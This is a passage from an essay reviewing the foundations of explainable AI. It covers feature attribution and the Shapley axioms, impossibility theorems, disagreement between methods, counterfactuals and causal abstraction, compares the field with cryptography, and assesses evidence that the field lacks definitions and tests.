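The usual tests of faithfulness would not detect the problem either. Many of these tests remove a feature and check whether the model gets worse. Removing the rear recording does make it worse, so the test shows that the recording is important. The tests only compare an explanation with the model, so this isn't a fault in them.

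A method called Pattern gives the rear recording 0. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The output here is the voice, which has no covariance with the hum.

A method that gave every feature an importance of 0 would have the statistical association property, which is why Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient. A more serious problem is that it considers features one at a time. Suppose that people get a disease if they carry exactly one of two gene variants, and that half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half the carriers of each variant get the disease, and so do half the non-carriers, so neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although the two together determine it completely. A method with the property could not mark either variant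 as important, even though Haufe and colleagues list the discovery of interacting genes among the things people want from XAI. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that importance still needs a clear definition for cases with interactions.

### The Shapley axioms

Another way to make attribution precise is to list the properties that the numbers should have and prove that only one set of numbers has them all. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee did this when they introduced SHAP in 2017. They observed that LIME and several other methods all express a prediction as a sum of contributions from features, and argued that Shapley values are the only such contributions that meet a few reasonable conditions. On this basis, they claimed to have unified feature attribution.

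The Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, v(S) is the worth of a set of features S, and the sum covers every set that doesn't contain j. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. This is the average over orders from the loan example, written for any number of features.

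In their classic form, the conditions are four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the worth of all the features together, minus the worth of none.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never adds anything gets 0.
- **Additivity.** If the worth of every set is the sum of two simpler quantities, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those quantities.

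To see why only one method satisfies all four, suppose that three features are worth 12 when all of them are present and nothing otherwise. Every other feature gets 0 by the dummy axiom, and the three features get 4 each by symmetry and efficiency. Any assignment of worth to sets is a sum of simple cases like this one, some with negative amounts, so additivity determines the features' values in every other case.

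The proof is sound, but it takes v as given. Someone has to decide what value v takes when a feature is missing, because a model that expects two recordings can't run on one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several solutions. A researcher can replace the missing feature with a fixed reference value such as 0 or with values drawn from other cases, or can use the model's expected output given the features that are present.

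The choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. With 0 as the reference value, the rear recording gets −2. With expected outputs, it gets 0.25 if the voice and the hum have the same distribution and average 0. The expected output is then 0 when neither recording is available. When only the front recording is available, and it is 5, the expected output is 2.5, because the voice and the hum contribute equally on average. The rear recording alone leaves the expectation at 0, and both together give 3. The rear recording therefore adds 0.5 if it comes second and nothing if it comes first, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The front recording gets 2.75.

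Both pairs of numbers add up to 3 and satisfy all four axioms. Wilming and colleagues also examined a version of v based on each feature's correlation with the target, which gives the suppressor exactly 0 in their example. The axioms lead people to the same attribution only if they already agree on what it means for a feature to be missing.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that "which of two attributions is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, and they propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions for researchers to report. The checklist would help readers interpret the numbers, but a developer couldn't use it to decide whether to act on −2 or 0.25, since both could come with a perfect checklist.

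### What attributions can't reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can be no better than guessing at this. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's slope along a path from a baseline to the case being explained.

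Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

An example with one feature contains the main idea. Suppose a model predicts a plant's growth from the water it receives, and that the baseline is no water. Consider two possible models:

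| Water (litres) | Growth, model P | Growth, model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Models P and Q both predict growth of 1 for a plant given one litre of water and 0 for a plant given none, so completeness requires the attribution to water to be 1 in both cases. But more water would increase growth under model P and reduce it under model Q, so a gardener who sees only an attribution of +1 for water can't tell which model produced it.

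Any rule for interpreting the attribution must therefore treat the two models alike. If the rule gives "add water" with probability p, it is right about P with probability p and about Q with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the gardener ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the case in question, as long as some baseline cases lie outside that neighbourhood and the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are. To extend the proof to models with many features, they use models that respond only to the feature of interest, and linearity then reduces the problem to one feature.

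The theorem guarantees that misleading models exist, but not that training tends to produce them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the case being explained, such as LIME or measuring the model's slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing, though the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people need to know what a single pixel does.

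The gardener can easily solve this problem by running the model again with slightly more water. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect more than 90% of models that respond noticeably to small changes in those features, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

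So the theorem doesn't show that attributions are false. "Water: +1" correctly tells someone how the prediction for one litre differs from the prediction for none. It becomes misleading when people use it to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. This inference isn't valid in general, because positive and negative effects can cancel in an average.

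*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of strongly correlated features. Suppose two front microphones sit side by side and make almost identical recordings. One training run may produce a model that relies on the left microphone, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the right. A faithful ranking puts a different microphone first for each model. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one (in a different sense from Bilodeau and colleagues') must put one microphone above the other. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof takes only a few lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. An obvious response is to give up completeness and report that the microphones are tied.

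### How often methods disagree

For the two recordings of 5 and 2, the methods discussed so far give quite different attributions:

| Method | Front recording | Rear recording | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | Change in output if the recording rises by 1 |
| Shapley values with silence as reference | 5 | −2 | Share of the difference from silence |
| Shapley values from expected outputs | 2.75 | 0.25 | Average change in the expected output when the recording becomes available |
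| Pattern | Variance of the voice | 0 | Covariance with the output |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this happens in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees rarely minded that the numbers differed, because they knew the methods used different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

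Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. One, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a feature only if it also has the same position in both. They then compared six attribution methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs.

For a neural network trained on criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Agreement was worse for the news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, meaning that fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position. For the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only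 0.001 when ranking individual pixels.

In a separate online study, data scientists and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with a model's complexity because different methods then produce different false explanations. That may be part of the reason, but their results also fit a simpler one, which is that methods tend to disagree when they measure different things. On tabular data, Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's slope by its value. The methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other. Gradient and SmoothGrad both estimate the effect of small changes,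 while Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input both divide up a difference from a baseline. In the microphone example, the row with 1 and −1 gives the effect of small changes, the row with 5 and −2 divides up the difference from a baseline, and neither is false.

If so, disagreement between two methods suggests a problem with one of them only if both are meant to measure the same thing. Some data scientists look for "the most important features", but each method defines these differently.

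Later researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement or find its causes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This may make a model easier to describe, but agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are useful. For example, all the methods could identify the rear recording as important and still leave people with the wrong idea about the hum.

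Other work shows that using only one method doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model and finds that attributions can differ even when the models' predictions agree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaces a feature's exact values with a few broad ranges. This changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% the class stayed the same while the SHAP values changed a lot. The change was mostly in the size of the attributions, not in which feature ranked first. With LIME, rerunning the same explanation changed the ranking more than switching to ranges did.

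### A precise goal and the right goal

Counterfactual explanations come with a formula that states what they are looking for. For an input x and a desired output y*, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y*)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the output for x′ is far from y*, and λ sets the term's weight. Maximising over λ heavily penalises any remaining gap, so the search must find an input that gives the desired output. Among those inputs, it selects the one with the smallest distance d from the original.

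Moshkovitz and colleagues praise this objective for its precision. Páez objects that a counterfactual shows people how to get a different output but not why it would be different. In his view, a person who has only the counterfactual doesn't grasp how the features are connected to each other or to the prediction.

The microphone example shows that both have a point. Suppose someone wants to know which recordings would have made the model output 0, meaning no voice. The nearest such point to (5, 2) in straight-line distance is (3.5, 3.5), about 2.1 away. This is the correct solution to the formula, and anyone can check that 3.5 − 3.5 = 0. But it describes a room in which the speaker has stopped talking and the hum has become louder. If only the speaker had stopped, the recordings would have been (2, 2), which is 3 away. The formula's solution includes a change in the hum that has nothing to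 do with the voice, and a person who sees only (3.5, 3.5) may not realise that the model subtracts one recording from the other.

Páez rejects counterfactuals as a route to understanding even when they meet their objective perfectly, so his objection doesn't show that the objective is imprecise. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept that a faithful counterfactual can be useless, for instance if it involves changing a person's age or race. The goal of counterfactual explanation is therefore well defined, but it may be wrong for a particular person. One counterfactual may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know which error to correct, but a scientist who wants to know how the model works needs more than one. A larger set could reveal the subtraction.

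Páez also argues that genuine counterfactuals require laws or a full causal model, because otherwise there is no basis for saying what would have happened. This is true of counterfactuals about the room, but we can check a counterfactual about the model by computing f(3.5, 3.5), which requires no theory of sound.

Haufe and colleagues praise a more ambitious formula for changes in the world, developed by Amir-Hossein Karimi and others. It replaces changes to inputs with actions in a causal model, and is used to find the smallest action that gives the desired output. With a causal model of the room, that action would be to silence the speaker, and the solution would be (2, 2). This formula is closer to what many people want, but it is much harder to use. Karimi and others also showed that finding the best action generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which researchers rarely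 have and can't recover from observations alone.

Mathematics can't determine which of these problems to solve. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a formal definition matches what people need, and they recommend that teams from several disciplines agree on one with the people concerned. Their own definition, the statistical association property, is as precise as the counterfactual formula, but counterfactuals fall short of it because they include suppressors. Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, present counterfactuals as a good example. Since two precise goals can conflict, someone has to choose between them by deciding what the explanation is for.

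### Frameworks for the whole field

Some researchers have tried to define explanation so that every method falls under one theory. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) defines an explanation as the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them. The facts are basic mathematical ones, such as a network's parameters or gradients. It defines interpretation separately, as assigning meaning to an explanation. For an image classifier, the explanation might be a map of which pixels affect the output most, and the interpretation would be that the classifier recognises a chicken by its beak.

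In the suppressor example, the explanation that the rear recording contributes −2 relative to silence is correct, but interpreting it to mean that the hum carries information about the voice is wrong. Many disputes about whether a method is misleading may be about interpretations that its designers never stated.

Palacio and colleagues think shared definitions would also help researchers compare methods. They draw a parallel with research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that make a model give the wrong output. Researchers proposed many defences without agreeing on what an attacker could do, and others quickly broke those defences. Researchers then moved towards stating their assumptions explicitly.

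But the most important part of their definition isn't mathematical. The definition requires an explanation to help people understand something but provides no test of understanding, which is the gap Páez complained about. Palacio and colleagues use the framework to compare LIME, SHAP and a third method. This suggests that the framework can organise a discussion, but not that other researchers would reach the same verdicts with it.

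Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, offer what they call a unifying theory. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the processes that lead from one to another, mostly by studying how processes combine. An explaining system is a process

η : X × P → Y × E

which takes an input from X and parameters from P, and returns a prediction in Y and an explanation in E. A further process compares predictions with the right answers and updates the parameters, and the cycle repeats. Leaving E empty gives an ordinary learning system that explains nothing.

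Barbiero and colleagues define an explanation as either a set of sentences in a formal language or a mathematical structure that gives those sentences a meaning. In one of their examples, a system explains its classification of images with the sentence "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane". They show that their framework covers ordinary neural networks and systems that search for a good network design. They also borrow a result from logic to guarantee that people can change the notation of an explanation without changing its content, because translating a sentence into another vocabulary in the right way doesn't affect whether it is true.

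The framework is very general because it doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model, relevant to the prediction or comprehensible to anyone. A program that attached "Saturn is in Pisces" to every output would count as an explaining system. Barbiero and colleagues write that their definition incorporates the Handbook's, but it does so by dropping the condition that an explanation should help people understand something. The definition specifies precisely where explanations occur in a learning system but gives no way to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Their examples of learning systems redescribe existing algorithms in the new notation, which demonstrates the framework's range but gives other researchers little reason to adopt it.

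Causal abstraction is narrower and has been more useful to researchers. The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and others developed it to define precisely what it means for a network to carry out a given simple algorithm. A network does so if parts of it correspond to the algorithm's steps and changing those parts has the same effects as changing the steps.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher identifies the part that seems to store the sum of the first two numbers, runs the network on (4, 5, 9), and records what this part contains. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the part's contents with the recorded value. If the explanation is right, that value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the part instead stores the sum of the last two numbers, the value is 5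 + 9 = 14, and the network should output 1 + 14 = 15. Without the replacement, both networks would output the correct sum for every input, so comparing their outputs would not distinguish them.

This provides a definition and a test that an explanation can fail. The test can also give a graded score, such as the share of replacements that produce the predicted result. Geiger and others applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, and found evidence that it determines whether a price lies within a given range by checking the lower and upper limits separately. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, which replaced Texas with California inside a language model and got "Sacramento", follows similar logic.

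Causal abstraction doesn't determine which algorithm to test. The whole network counts as a perfect abstraction of itself, but it is too complex to read. A single step from input to output is also a perfect abstraction of the network, though it doesn't show how the network computes its output. The test also becomes too easy to pass if researchers can use any mathematical relationship, however complicated, to match parts of the network to steps of the algorithm, because the relationship itself could then do most of the computation. Researchers therefore have to restrict the relationships they allow, but the theory doesn't specify which restrictions to use.

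It also covers only the model. For the two recordings, it could establish that a network subtracts x2 from x1, which is more informative than the attributions of 5 and −2. But to understand why subtraction recovers the voice, a person also has to know that both microphones pick up the same hum, which no experiment on the network alone can reveal.

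## What a unifying foundation would be, and whether the field needs one

Causal abstraction lets researchers test claims about the steps inside a model, but it doesn't help them decide whether a refused loan applicant should get Shapley values or a counterfactual. People who find explainable AI (XAI) fragmented often want a unifying foundation for it, by which they may mean any of four things:

- a definition of explanation that covers everything XAI methods produce
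- a test of success on which researchers can score every method
- a formal theory from which they can derive the right method for a problem
- a schema, or form, with blanks for things like the audience and the purpose, which they fill in differently for each project

Any of these would be worth having if it helped researchers compare methods, reject some of them and build on each other's results, though they wouldn't all help equally.

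If everyone defined an explanation as true information about what an output depended on, that would rule out telling a coma patient's relatives about the position of Saturn. But it wouldn't settle whether the applicant's Shapley values or the counterfactual is the better explanation, because both are true. A definition can also rule out too much. Some researchers hold that every explanation must address why one thing happened and not another. Räz disagrees, because people may reasonably ask which data about them produced a decision. That question involves no contrast, yet an applicant whose file the lender has mixed up with someone else's needs it answered.

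A shared test would be better for comparing methods. Researchers could measure, for instance, how well people predict a model's next decision after seeing each kind of explanation. Rising scores would suggest that the field was advancing. But the method with the highest score might be useless to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

A formal theory would start from a precisely stated question and yield a method and a proof that the method answers it. The Shapley axioms come close to this for feature attribution, though people still have to choose what it means for a feature to be missing. The category-theoretic framework is much more general, but nobody can use it to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

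Proofs may also be hardest to get where people most need them. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, compares XAI with clustering, the task of sorting data into groups without labels. Researchers wanted guarantees that their clustering algorithms would find the right groups, but could get them only under assumptions so strong that anyone could see the groups by looking at the data. Similarly, a model that subtracts one microphone recording from another is easy to prove things about but hardly needs explaining. The comparison holds for guarantees of success but not for proofs of failure. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients applies to flexible models such as neural networks, so theory can rule out some uses of a method even where it can't guarantee that any use will succeed.

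The role-relative definitions are schemas. Räz has another, based on the parts of machine learning: the system in the world, the dataset, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the training procedure. A researcher fills it in by naming the part to be explained and the parts that explain it. A heatmap uses the model to explain one output, whereas some research on why networks perform well on new data uses the model and its training to explain the whole function. Räz borrows the idea of a schema from mathematics, where a measure of distance must take two points and return a non-negative number. This requirement excludes anything of the wrong form but doesn't determine which measure to use.

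Räz's schema also allows explanations that a theory of models alone would miss. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) gives the example of a facial recognition system that misclassified women of colour unusually often. The demographic make-up of the training data can explain this, but researchers who looked only inside the finished model might not discover that. However, a schema lets people compare two methods only if they fill in its blanks the same way, and it doesn't include a test.

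### What other fields have

In *Logic and Pragmatics in AI Explanation*, Tsai and Carroll (2022) compare explainability with usability. They contrast a logical view, in which an explanation is an accurate model of a computation, with a pragmatic view, in which it is a speech act that must be intelligible, trustworthy and useful to the listener. They write that people once understood usability in these two ways too, but that the concept then developed through empirical work and became more useful.

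The international standard for usability defines it by how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users can reach specified goals in a specified context. Designers have managed well enough with this schema, but they have an advantage over XAI researchers, because people who fail to book a train ticket on a badly designed website usually notice. A loan applicant may be satisfied with a false explanation, so XAI researchers also have to check explanations against the model.

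Cryptography is the best example of how definitions can transform a field. Cryptographers used to design a cipher, wait for someone to break it, patch it and start again. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali helped establish a different procedure, in which cryptographers first define what it means for a scheme to be secure, then design one and prove that it meets the definition as long as some simpler component is secure.

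Under such a definition, an attacker names two messages, say AA and AB. Someone tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and shows the attacker the result. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can identify the message noticeably more often than by guessing. A cipher that shifts every letter by the same secret amount fails, because AA always becomes a doubled letter and AB never does. A one-time pad, which shifts each letter by its own random amount, passes because any encrypted pair of letters is equally likely to come from either message. Cryptographers can therefore use the definition to tell a bad cipher from a good one before anyone relies on it.

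*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) says that definitions changed cryptography more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies did. Rogaway, a leading designer of such definitions, warns that the paper is "rather heavy in personal opinion and viewpoint", but others agree that definitions are important. According to *Psst—It's The Definition*, Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, mostly for creating the right definition of security, not for a deep theorem. That definition still needed more work afterwards.

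However, cryptographers did not find a single definition that covers everything. A one-time pad is secure for one message, but if someone uses it for two and both results begin with the same letter, an attacker knows that the messages do too. Security with reused keys therefore needs its own definition. In the lecture slides *Definitions!*, Albrecht asks separately what it means to generate random-looking bits, for a block cipher (which scrambles data in fixed-length chunks) to be secure, and for an encryption scheme to be secure. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *How to Write a Security Definition* develops two definitions for encryption alone. These definitions have a common style, and cryptographers can prove how some of them are related.

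The history of cryptography also weakens Páez's objection that a stipulated definition of explanation would be arbitrary. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, insists that people invent definitions rather than discover them. Cryptographers stipulate what "secure" means and revise the definition if schemes that meet it turn out to be unsafe. Researchers still risk defining whatever they enjoy working on. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, presents cryptographic work as reflecting its community's sensibilities more than what the community aims to study. XAI researchers who like optimisation problems could easily define explanation as one and end up with a precise definition that is no use to applicants or doctors.

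A more important limit of the comparison with cryptography is that XAI depends on how people understand explanations. The attacker in a security definition can be any program, so cryptographers don't need to know how people think. XAI researchers don't need to know this either when they define facts about a model, such as the nearest input that would change its output, but they can't prove that a doctor will understand the result.

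Philosophers of science have worked on explanation for longer than anyone in XAI, and they have no agreed theory of it. Räz writes that none has emerged since Hempel's work in 1948, and that the properties most explanations share are too unspecific to count as a theory. Biologists still worked out how cells make proteins without settling whether explanations must cite laws or mechanisms, because they could test particular claims about ribosomes. So a field can accumulate explanations without defining explanation, as long as its members can find out which explanations are wrong.

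### The case for pluralism

Räz is a pluralist about explanations in machine learning. He thinks there are several kinds and that nobody should try to reduce them to one, mainly because people ask such different questions. A loan applicant wants to know about one refusal. A theorist may want to know why large neural networks work well on new data when they have enough parameters that we would expect them to memorise their training data. Räz reports that nobody has a satisfactory answer to the theorist's question, and he expects the answer to be at least partly statistical. A counterfactual about one loan doesn't address that question.

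Some explanations only show how something could happen. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can in principle approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. This helps explain how networks can be so versatile. It doesn't explain how training finds a good approximation, since the networks in the proofs may be unrealistically large and aren't built the way real networks are trained.

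Machine learning isn't the same as science, so Räz doesn't argue that it must have many kinds of explanation just because science does. He hopes people can identify a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each and a clear account of why those answers explain. He calls this a "heterogeneous theory of explanations" and admits that nobody has identified these sets yet.

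Parts of such a theory would be easy to write. For example, a complete description of a model's function specifies what the model would do with any input, so anyone who can understand the description does not need separate counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are useful when the complete description is too complicated to understand. This relation holds for any audience, and it gives researchers a reason to prefer one kind of explanation to another without claiming that either is the only real kind.

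Páez's pluralism is different because he accepts many methods but thinks they share an aim, understanding. That would give the field some unity. But if understanding means being able to do whatever the context requires, it is another term that researchers have to define for each context.

Pluralism can also protect bad methods. If an attribution fails to predict what happens when a feature changes, its designer can always say that it was meant to answer another question. This defence is reasonable only if the designer named the question beforehand. Pluralists therefore need at least a test for each question and a schema that makes people state which question they are answering.

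### Does the lack of a foundation do harm?

Moshkovitz and colleagues have collected the most direct evidence. They searched six recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences, for abstracts containing words like "explainable" and "interpretability". They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the 617 papers that mainly claimed to study explainability and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to the model's answers:

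- 77% of papers proposed a new method as their main contribution.
- 11% gave a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve.
- 56% tested whether explanations were faithful.
- 11% included a study with users.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and they agreed with it on 22, or 88%. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare properties. If the model had been wrong 12% of the time on every question, it would have reported formal definitions in about 12% of papers even if none contained one. The errors were probably not spread so evenly, but 25 checks across 20 questions can't show which questions the model was bad at. The 11% figure is therefore unreliable, though the model would have to have missed many definitions for most papers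 to contain one.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. The model classified papers by whether they claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of what "interpretability or explainability entails". A paper with an exact formula for finding counterfactuals but no definition of explainability could easily get a "no", even though Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactuals for having a clear objective. So the 11% may underestimate how many papers have a precise goal.

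The sample also covers more than the post-hoc methods meant to help stakeholders, which are the main target of Moshkovitz and colleagues' criticism. The model classified only about a quarter of the papers as mainly about post-hoc explanation and about half as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. The sample did not include human-computer interaction conferences, whose researchers run user studies more often. A further check on papers from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference found user studies in about 19% and 20% of papers, respectively, and formal definitions in 0% and 4%.

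We also don't know whether 77% is unusually high. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't compare it with the share of papers that propose new methods in a field that has clearly made progress, such as image recognition. If most papers in that field also propose new methods, we can learn little from the figure about what is wrong with XAI.

They also surveyed people who had used explanation methods. Of 43 respondents, nine had used only readable models, so the main results cover the other 34, about 71% of whom worked in academia. These 34 reported using 40 different methods. More of them had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Eight hadn't evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight expected the explanations to be right because they matched their existing beliefs.

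Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1%) didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number said the methods had helped them significantly, and another 11 said moderately. The two groups of 15 may not overlap, but at least seven respondents must have found the methods moderately or significantly helpful without knowing how to check the explanations, since 15 and 26 add up to seven more than 34. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

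Three of the nine people who used only readable models also didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Nine is a very small group, but if its answers are typical, the lack of definitions for post-hoc methods is only part of the problem. A readable model is its own faithful explanation, so these three may have been unsure what else a good explanation should do.

### Are missing definitions the cause?

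Moshkovitz and colleagues show that few papers define their aims and that many users can't tell good explanations from bad ones, but they don't show that the missing definitions cause the lack of progress. Showing that would require comparing research that started from a clear definition with research that didn't, to see which led to results others could use.

Counterfactual explanations allow a rough version of this comparison, because they have had an exact objective since 2017. In the survey, about 26% of respondents had used them, compared with 71% for feature attribution, which has no agreed definition. A clear objective evidently wasn't enough to make a method popular, and it hasn't led most researchers to test counterfactuals on people. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, cite a review in which 36 of 127 works on counterfactual methods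 (28%) included an evaluation with humans. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11% for the field, but the samples are too different for the gap to mean much.

Incentives are another possible cause. In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010), the theoretical computer scientist Richard Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) couldn't imagine a leading conference accepting a paper whose only contribution was a new definition, though he thought perhaps one should. If reviewers mostly reward new methods, researchers will write papers about new methods even when they know their aims are vague. Moshkovitz and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they ask reviewers to treat problem formulation and evaluation design as contributions in their own right.

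In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls how a workshop on practical uses of XAI, which Srinivas and colleagues organised in 2023, led them to worry about the field. It received surprisingly few papers on applications. They thought the successful applications might be hidden inside companies, which is partly why they surveyed users. Srinivas doubts whether anyone can say what XAI tools now make possible that was hard to do without them.

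There is better evidence that XAI suffers from a lack of agreed tests. The most common complaints in the survey were about checking explanations and conveying them to end users. In Krishna and colleagues' study, most people who saw conflicting explanations either used an arbitrary rule or didn't know what to do. A test of whether an attribution answers their particular question might have helped them decide which numbers to trust, but a definition of "explanation" would not have.

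### A checklist

What Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend in practice is closer to a schema with tests than to a theory. They ask five questions about any paper on explainability:

1. Does it define its goal precisely, given who will use the explanation and why? Extracting "human-understandable concepts" from a model fails if the paper doesn't specify what a concept is.
2. Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
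3. Does it test whether explanations are faithful, using tests that suit its goal? A picture that looks convincing isn't a test.
4. Does it describe a real use? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. Does it test the method with people in the setting where they would use it, or at least with a substitute that predicts how well people do there?

They don't require a mathematical definition of the goal, but the definition must specify what needs explaining and to whom. They also want researchers to treat general virtues such as simplicity and stability as hypotheses. A short explanation may help a loan applicant but leave out what a developer needs to find a bug, so researchers should check for each task whether shorter explanations help.

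The second question may be the most useful because researchers can use it to reject a method before they agree on what an explanation is. Afroogh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones. Some methods, notably Guided Backpropagation, still produced similar heatmaps, so those heatmaps can't show much of what the network learned. Srinivas concedes that good papers may fail parts of the checklist, and that the team's own papers do. But Srinivas makes an exception for this question and suggests that authors consider removing claims that nobody could easily test.

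Srinivas also hopes for a single XAI challenge like ImageNet, a photograph-labelling competition in which everyone agreed that better scores meant progress in computer vision. This goes further than the paper, which lists the search for an ImageNet of XAI as an open problem. The paper doesn't call for one universal benchmark for studies with people, because tasks and users vary too much. Its position is more convincing. A photograph of a dog has the same correct label for every viewer, but the best explanation of a rejected application depends on whether the reader is the applicant or a regulator. A shared challenge could still work for a narrower problem, such as recovering an algorithm that someone has deliberately built into a network.

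### Should the theory come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that the field isn't mature enough for foundations, since many existing methods are broken and building a theory around them would be pointless. They reply that they want a framework of goals and evaluations for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. This reply is good, and it also shows how loosely people use the word "foundation".

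Another objection is that new methods can help practitioners now, whereas foundational work may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that neglecting foundational work would be shortsighted, because good principles could save researchers from dead ends. That may be true, but they offer no evidence about how long the work would take or how likely it is to succeed. They don't propose a pause on new methods, so the disagreement is about how to divide researchers' time.

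One objection is that theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning, where engineers built networks that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still unfinished. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their methods improving, because predictions became more accurate and everyone used similar benchmarks. They see no such sign of progress in XAI, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

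If they are right about deep learning, it succeeded without a definition of intelligence or a theory of why networks generalise. Shared tests were enough for results to accumulate. This supports the demand for better evaluation but counts against the idea that XAI must define explanation before it can progress.

Their claim that XAI has no signal is also a little too strong. By their own count, 76% of the papers claimed to show a concrete benefit in an experiment, such as finding a bug or a misleading pattern in the data. Researchers made these claims about their own methods, and the language model didn't check whether they were true. But a developer who removes a bug and sees the model improve has received a signal of some kind, although it is hard to compare bugs found by different groups.

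### An agenda of 28 problems

Longo and 18 colleagues, including Páez, published a manifesto for the field in 2024. It sets out 28 open problems in nine categories, from explaining generative models to reducing the imbalance of power between companies and individuals. Several concern foundations. The manifesto acknowledges that there is no agreed account of understanding and no gold standard for a good explanation. It also says that nobody has clear criteria for when an explanation is incorrect, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrong one.

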